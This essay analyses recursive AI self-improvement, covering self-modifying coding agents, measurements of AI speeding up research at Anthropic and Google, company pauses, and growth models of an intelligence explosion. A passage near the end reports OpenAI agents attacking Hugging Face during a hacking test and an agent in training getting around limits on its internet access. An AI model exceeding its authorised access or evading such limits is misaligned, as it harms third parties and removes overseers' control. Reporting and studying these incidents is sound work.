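The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Later systems try to avoid this assumption. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do. This makes sense for a seed AI, since an agent with a mediocre coding score might still be good at producing better agents.

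The assumption that an agent that improves at its task also improves at editing its own code fails most clearly outside programming. An agent could get better at writing poetry, for example, without getting better at editing code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent modifies the whole program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

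A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and how it organises calls to the language model. The model's weights, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of iterations stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is also fixed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lasting changes to a system from "recursive development", which alters how the system generates, evaluates or accepts later changes. Hyperagents can alter how they generate changes, but people still control how the system evaluates those changes.

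On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also had them predict whether conferences would accept research papers, and write the reward functions used to train a simulated robot. After 100 iterations, they were right about 71% of unseen papers, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. Their score on the robot task rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from training the robot directly on the test measure.

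Accuracy on papers started at zero only because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format. Guessing would have scored much higher, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks scored 59% and 0.348, and the differences from Hyperagents' scores were not statistically significant. Hyperagents may therefore have saved people the work of adapting the system without producing much better results.

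One experiment tested the meta agent, which makes the improvements, separately from the task agent. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had practised on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, then ran 50 iterations with the meta agent held fixed. The table shows the median gain in the fraction of grades that matched those of human experts.

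| Transferred from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both agents | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the earlier runs had made it better at producing improvements, even in a field it had not worked in before. During those runs, hyperagents added code to track performance and keep a record of what they had tried. In one case, accuracy at judging papers fell from 61% to 52% because the agent had begun to accept almost every paper. The system recorded this as an overcorrection and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

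This is better evidence of strong self-improvement than the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations, because it measures the improver directly. But the large gap depends partly on the starting point. The new grading agent also began by giving answers in the wrong format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix even that in 50 iterations.

In longer runs, the advantage nearly disappeared. After 200 iterations in which the meta agent could keep changing, a system that started from the original hyperagent reached 0.61 and one that started from a transferred hyperagent reached 0.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred system had already reached 0.63 in 50 iterations with its meta agent frozen, so running four times as many iterations and letting the meta agent change added only 0.01. Earlier experience seems to have helped hyperagents improve sooner rather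 than reach a higher level.

Zhang and colleagues show that an improver can change itself and become more useful, at least when it starts out very basic. They acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Improvement without task scores

Running every new agent on coding tasks is expensive, and repeated selection on the same tasks may favour agents that suit only those tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, published in November, try to avoid both problems with a system called ELITE. Each round has three stages:

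- A language model studies the current agent's code and proposes seven separate improvements.
- The system builds each improvement into its own copy of the agent. Automatic checks reject copies that don't run properly or that change files they shouldn't.
- The model compares the remaining copies and rewrites the most compatible improvements as one new agent. If this agent passes stricter checks, it replaces the old one.

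In one round, for example, one copy could report whether a command had failed but stopped responding when the command produced a lot of output. Another could read all the output but didn't report failures. The combined agent read all the output and reported failures.

ELITE can edit the agent's scaffold, while the language model, the automatic checks and the three-stage procedure stay fixed. Ren and colleagues compared it with the Darwin and Huxley machines over ten rounds, starting all three systems from the same agent and using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley machines could use scores from 60 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, while ELITE received no task scores. The table gives averages over three runs for the improved agents.

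| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost 27 points on the tasks that guided it and lost about a point on each of the other benchmarks. Gains had carried over much better in its original experiments, but those experiments started from a weaker agent with more obvious faults. Once an agent is reasonably good, a rising score on one set of tasks may be very weak evidence of its general ability.

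ELITE gained slightly less on SWE-bench Pro but improved on all three benchmarks. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, whose starting agent solved only a third of the Pro tasks, it gained 12 points on Pro instead of 26. The Self-Taught Optimizer also gained more with a stronger model, though here the weaker model still improved.

The system still evaluates changes, using automatic checks and the model's own judgement to decide which to keep. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks, the final agent scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro and did much worse than the starting agent on the other two benchmarks. The checks can confirm that an agent works, but not that it is more capable. In one run, the system accepted two changes that lowered the agent's score, and nobody could know this until the researchers tested it afterwards.

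Most of the gain in that run came from the first accepted change, which raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added only five points in total. A test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and an established human-built scaffold was more encouraging, with the score rising from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted change, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six.

Ren and colleagues tested seven altered versions of ELITE, but none kept the original agent as the editor throughout. Their results therefore show that an agent's code can improve without task scores, but not that the improved agent became better at making improvements.

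### The limits of changing only the scaffold

All these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged. They get better at using a model that people trained, and the choice of model can matter more than the self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks and ended at 30.7% on the full benchmark. The simple starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no self-improvement, and the improved scaffold raised that to only 33.3%. Similarly, the agent that ELITE improved with Qwen solved fewer SWE-bench Pro tasks than the unimproved agent with DeepSeek.

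A good scaffold can also help a later model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks, while the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5%. The starting scaffold had evidently kept the newer model from using most of its ability. But a system can remove such an obstacle only once. The small gains late in these runs are consistent with the ceiling that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assumed for a frozen model, though they don't prove that it exists.

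The benchmarks might also hide further progress. Tests can reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones, and models may have seen some of the tasks in training, which Zhang and colleagues considered likely for SWE-bench. A benchmark becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. In its best run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 54 of the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, so even a much better agent could have solved only six more.

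The runs were also short, lasting between 10 and 200 iterations. Cost is less of a reason for this than it used to be. The 2025 run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000, while Ren and colleagues' smaller run with a cheaper model cost $45.

A rising score over a longer run would not be enough to show recursion. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey that compares software agents with robots, gives two conditions for recursion. What a system keeps from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the improver must use its gains to help produce its own next improvement. Researchers could test this by saving the improver every hundred iterations, then giving each saved version the same simple agent to improve, the same budget and a set of new tasks.

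Suppose the improvers saved at the start and after 100, 200 and 300 iterations raise the simple agent's score by 10, 15, 22 and 32 points. Improvement would then be speeding up. If the gains were 10, 15, 17 and 18 points, improvement would be levelling off, even if the latest agent had the highest score so far. The experiment would also need several repeats, and a comparison run in which the original agent made every edit on the same budget. None of the published runs comes close to this design.

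Even a run that passed the test would probably stop accelerating once the scaffold was getting most of what it could from the model. To go further, the system would have to improve the model as well. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the Darwin Gödel Machine might one day rewrite the code that trains its model, but left this for future work because it would take so much computing power. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has taken a step in that direction by speeding up the training of its own underlying models.

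## AI companies using AI to build AI

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. Google's engineers still had to choose the problem, check the result and use it in a training run.

We can therefore treat a whole AI company, including its people, as the self-improving system. The people still decide what to try and what to release, and they raise the money for the chips.

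### What AlphaEvolve saved

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models then propose edits, the system runs and scores the edited programs, and the best ones become starting points for further edits.

In this case the program was part of a kernel for multiplying large matrices, a routine that a chip runs over and over. The chip's fast memory is too small to hold whole matrices, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size, and the evaluator timed the kernel on Google's own chips.

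According to Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel alone could have saved more than that.

The 1% saving does little to increase the next one. Even on the generous assumption that a model trained with 1% more computing power finds savings that are 1% larger, the next saving would be 1.01% instead of 1%, an increase of 0.01 percentage points. For the loop to sustain itself through this saving alone, each 1% would have to lead to another full 1%, a hundred times as much. The gain was also small compared with ordinary progress. Genewein and colleagues estimated roughly tenfold yearly growth in computing power and efficiency, which gives AI developers a 1% gain about every day and a half.

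The engineering time saved may matter more, since AlphaEvolve did in days what would have taken engineers months. But its developers called the gains moderate and expected them to take months to benefit each new version of AlphaEvolve.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the loop across a whole company. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

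METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, so that researchers can compare models across several years. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

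Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but METR was confident that this did not explain the acceleration, because the power used for training was not growing any faster than before. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered other explanations, such as a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, and found that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

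The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

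The index also mainly covers tasks that are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may have accelerated less. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concern that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

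Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster, but accepted that leaving this out makes METR's work harder to verify. His reason is plausible, but accepting the 80% figure now depends almost entirely on trusting METR.

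The claim about seed AI requires the pace of progress to keep rising as the models improve. A single doubling would not be an intelligence explosion. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old speed for ten years, it would make twenty years of progress but never accelerate again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tentatively concluded in September that the feedback loop between AI and AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

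### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. As Cotra explains, Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than computing power or other inputs.

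In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that the loop is weaker than the company's more striking figures suggested.

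Later estimates were also a little below two. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi lists at least 1.5 from the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, about 1.7 from the one for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR. The last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it doesn't mean Anthropic sped up by that much in a few weeks. thezvi points out that with only the public models, one could still argue for a single jump in ability and no change in the underlying rate.

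In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

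No measurement described here is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The comparison period adds further uncertainty, because the threshold refers to the fastest earlier rate, while METR used an average over 19 months that may have been slow. The August finding is therefore poor evidence against a doubling, and METR's result is only moderate evidence for one.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

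### Code, training tasks and the work that Claude leads

Anthropic has also published measures of how much its models contribute. The figures for September and the third quarter of 2026 come from the stock-market filing, which Business Standard reported on in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Most of the others come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

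| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Over 90% in September 2026 |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times in the second quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times in the third quarter |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
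| Share of research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up from AI | About 4 times in March 2026 | About 12 times in October 2026 |

The share of code measures who wrote the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase, but not whether those lines mattered. Anthropic acknowledges that eightfold code output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter may also reflect a change of method, because the earlier figure describes the typical engineer and the later one is an average, which a few very heavy users could pull up.

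Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude made it 52 times as fast, a speedup 13 times as large. Anthropic warns against applying the 52-fold figure to real training runs, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. AlphaEvolve worked on code that Google's engineers had already optimised, and cut training time by 1%.

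The share of work that Claude leads is the measure closest to the seed AI claim, because it concerns who directs the work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure in September. It includes work that people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and an AI judge might be too generous about work by a similar AI. The share could also rise without people losing control of the important decisions, if Claude led many additional small projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Anthropic describes work of this kind, such as a long-postponed cleanup in which Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors.

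In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

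Anthropic also picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the best April model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best November model. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In an even mix of the two, it would prefer the best model's suggestion roughly 42% of the time, so researchers still had better judgement.

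### Why the measures differ so widely

Code output has risen 45-fold, the training task runs 52 times faster, and overall progress has perhaps doubled. All three can be true, because speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It also explains why a 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The table shows how much faster the whole process becomes.

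| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 8 times faster | AI is 52 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 times | 1.32 times | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 1.78 times | 1.96 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 4.7 times | 8.5 times | 10 times |

When AI helps with only a quarter of the work, making that quarter 8 times faster raises the overall pace almost as much as making it 52 times faster. To double the overall pace, AI has to cut the total time in half. The staff estimates are consistent with this. If AI makes people 12 times faster at 55% of the work that limits progress, and doesn't help with the rest, the company moves twice as fast.

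Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than engineers can review it. Employees also have more ideas for projects than the company can pursue. Writing an experiment's code faster doesn't reduce the computing power needed to run it, so a company with a fixed number of chips still has to choose which experiments to run.

The staff estimates are weak evidence. The 12-fold figure comes partly from informal polls on Slack. METR discounted these polls because people had put little effort into their answers. Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its employees' fourfold estimate. People may also overestimate the gain by counting the speedup on tasks they wouldn't have done without AI.

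The main weakness of Amdahl's law here is that it assumes the mix of work stays the same. When experiments become easier to set up, researchers run more of them and may find things they would have missed. Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly through this kind of routine work: researchers enlarge something, see what breaks and fix it. New ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind present language models, come years apart. On this view, the company would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose good problems.

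That may be right for a few years, but the limit in the table still applies. If people keep a tenth of the original work and do it no faster, the whole process can't exceed ten times its old speed. The limit would disappear if AI took over the last tenth as well, so the pace could rise suddenly after a long period of modest gains. METR saw no convincing sign that algorithms, computing power or data would become a bottleneck within twelve months. But its view changed several times during the investigation, and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

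### OpenAI's research intern and outside tests

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The announcement relied on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that a person had still needed to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, so the system often depended on people during the tasks as well as for setting research priorities. The company's next goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is an AI researcher by March 2028.

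In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat while its models improved on other measures. If he is right, benchmark scores can rise for some time without much effect on research. However, his argument interprets only one company's tests and predates METR's findings, which rely partly on Anthropic models that the public had not seen.

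Kirgis and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the two papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result.

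Two papers are a very small sample, and authors might judge an answer harshly because it differs from their own. Still, the result fits Anthropic's account of where its models are weak. Claude's agents did extremely well on the supervision problem, where they could see from a score after every experiment whether they were getting closer, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. AlphaGo Zero also had an external score, which gave it an advantage over language models that grade their own work.

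If this explanation is correct, the loop should first speed up the measurable parts of AI research, such as making training code faster or raising a benchmark score. METR's finding is about these well-specified tasks. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers had described early signs of such contributions.

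### Companies founded to close the loop

Some investors are funding companies whose main purpose is AI self-improvement. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had led work at Google on AI that lays out computer chips, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. They want to use AI to design better chips, then use those chips to train better AI. In January 2026 they raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, started another company, Recursive Superintelligence, to automate AI research.

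Socher's plan has the shorter loop because it doesn't have to wait for a factory to make new chips. But his company has to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have far more computing power and years of their own research data to learn from. The valuations reflect investors' hopes and are almost no evidence of whether either loop works.

### How people have slowed the loop

On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic used the time to move more people into security work and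 fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause sets progress back by less than six weeks, though, because researchers can keep improving data and algorithms during it.

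OpenAI had stopped parts of its loop earlier, after its agents got out of control. In July 2026, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access, and that OpenAI was pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported soon afterwards that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

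People controlled the data centres, so they could stop these systems. The companies had therefore not passed the takeoff threshold in any practical sense, however much of the code their models wrote. But the pauses were voluntary, and a company has less reason to pause if it expects its rivals to continue.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule aimed at the feedback loop itself. It will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones. Amodei, who had recommended 60 to 90 days, said Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

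How much such a waiting period slows research depends on how much better each model is than the last, since researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the new model would make research 10% faster, researchers lose 1.4 days of work by waiting 14 days and nine by waiting 90. If it would make research twice as fast, they lose 14 and 90 days. A waiting period therefore slows a strong self-improvement loop much more than a weak one. It also gives people time to examine a model before it affects its successor, although two weeks is short for finding a flaw that the model's developers missed during training.

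## Growth models of AI that improves AI

To forecast what happens after an AI speeds up research, we need to know how much the faster research improves the next AI. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked what return people or machines get from reinvesting intelligence to produce more of it. He described three scenarios but did not estimate the return.

In the "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work yield a result of 6, and adding that 6 to the million and starting again yields 6.0000026. In the "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth speeds up gradually as AI gets cheaper, because no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the total. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI rewrites its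 own software or gets hold of far more computers, and doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky based part of his argument for an intelligence explosion on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more work for each gain in intelligence. He calls this version of the argument very oversimplified. The evolutionary record is some evidence against the view that self-improvement would soon stall, but engineers search for improvements differently than evolution does and may find the same gains much harder or easier.

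In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom modeled the growth rate of a system's intelligence as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the difficulty stays constant and the system supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential. Growth can be faster than exponential only if the difficulty falls or the effort rises more than proportionally with intelligence. The ratio is a useful summary, but Bostrom had no way to measure either quantity.

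### The growth equation

Economists use a more exact version, which the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for innovation in general. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of *A* = *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>.

Here *A* is the level of software, meaning how much useful work a computer of fixed size can do, and *R* is the amount of research. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as much research makes progress 52% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of the software level slows progress by 29%.

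While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it on a fixed set of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research those chips can do. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. The exact form of the return factor is therefore *r* = λ/β.

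With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the whole infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years, the sum of 1 + 0.933 + 0.933<sup>2</sup> + … No real software can double infinitely often, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. If the two values are swapped, *r* is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. The table gives the total time in units of the first doubling.

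| Doublings | Software level, compared with the start | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 30 | About 1 billion times | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |

Growth continues in the last column even though *r* is below 1. This differs from the chain of follow-on gains that approached a limit of 20%, in which the AI used each improvement only once, to find the next. In the growth equation, the improved AI keeps doing research every day. Each doubling takes more work than the last, but the research continues, so the software level rises without limit.

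### Published estimates of the return factor

Researchers can estimate *r* from a past period of steady growth by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort doubles once a year and software efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year, *r* is 1.2.

Tadepalli (2026) collects the published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds one of his own. The others come from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

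| Estimate | Central value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Several kinds of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

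Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. The differences between the values greatly affect the timeline. Suppose λ is 0.6 and AI takes over all research when software efficiency is tripling every year, so that the first doubling takes about seven and a half months. All the doublings, including the first, then take about three and a half years if *r* is 1.89, but more than 23 years if it is 1.07.

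These estimates are probably too high. They mostly measure research effort by the number of researchers, but those researchers also had much more computing power for experiments every year. If the added computing power produced some of the progress, dividing all of it by the growth in staff overstates what additional researchers would achieve alone.

### The case for an explosion

Eth and Davidson make the fullest case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They imagine AI that can do every part of AI research, from choosing questions to training the next model. Soon after building it, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, which would immediately speed up progress. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on *r*, and their data suggest that software has probably improved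 faster than research effort has grown. They conclude that the first such systems might create dramatically more capable ones within months, without needing new chips.

The initial jump could matter more than *r*. Suppose automation multiplies research labour a thousandfold, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, so that *r* is 0.83. Progress would immediately become about 32 times faster, then slow by 7% with each doubling. The first ten doublings would take less than half the time that one doubling took before automation. An *r* below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, although this calculation assumes that nothing except research labour is scarce.

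Forethought considers two reasons that assumption might fail. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought replies that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If this continues, the same chips could run more experiments, and each generation of AI could take less time to train.

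### Thorstad's case against it

Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is a strong claim that needs strong evidence, and that several general facts about growth count against it. One is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

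The growth equation already accounts for this through β, and the chip figures are less discouraging than they seem. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, so each doubling of research brought roughly five doublings of density. If the only requirement were that *r* exceed 1, chips would have met it easily. But better chips also need new factories, so the result doesn't carry over directly to software.

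Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. One reply is that the scale is partly arbitrary, since a fixed gain in chess rating means the same odds of winning at any level. Another is that more efficient software can run more copies of an AI even if no copy gets smarter. The second reply holds for the amount of research, but adding equally capable researchers doesn't make a machine more intelligent. The objection is still a good reason not to treat a rise in *A* as an equal rise in intelligence.

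His remaining objections concern physical limits and bottlenecks. Transistors can't shrink forever, and a process can't go faster than its slowest essential part. A software explosion would avoid the limits on new chips for a while by using existing chips better, but a shortage of those chips would be harder to avoid.

### Computing power for experiments

A company could have a million automated researchers but only enough chips for a few large experiments. The researchers might make up for this by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute.

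Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour replaces compute well enough that an explosion still requires only λ > β. If σ is below 1, the available compute limits research effort, however much labour is added. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which they consider implausible. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. If labour and compute contribute equally, a λ of 0.6 counts as 0.3, and *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

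To estimate σ, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, while compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their simpler specification gives σ = 2.58, which means that companies use about 28% more compute per employee when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, staff and compute look like good substitutes.

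The other specification assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. This specification gives σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour can't replace experiments at all. The same companies' records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment.

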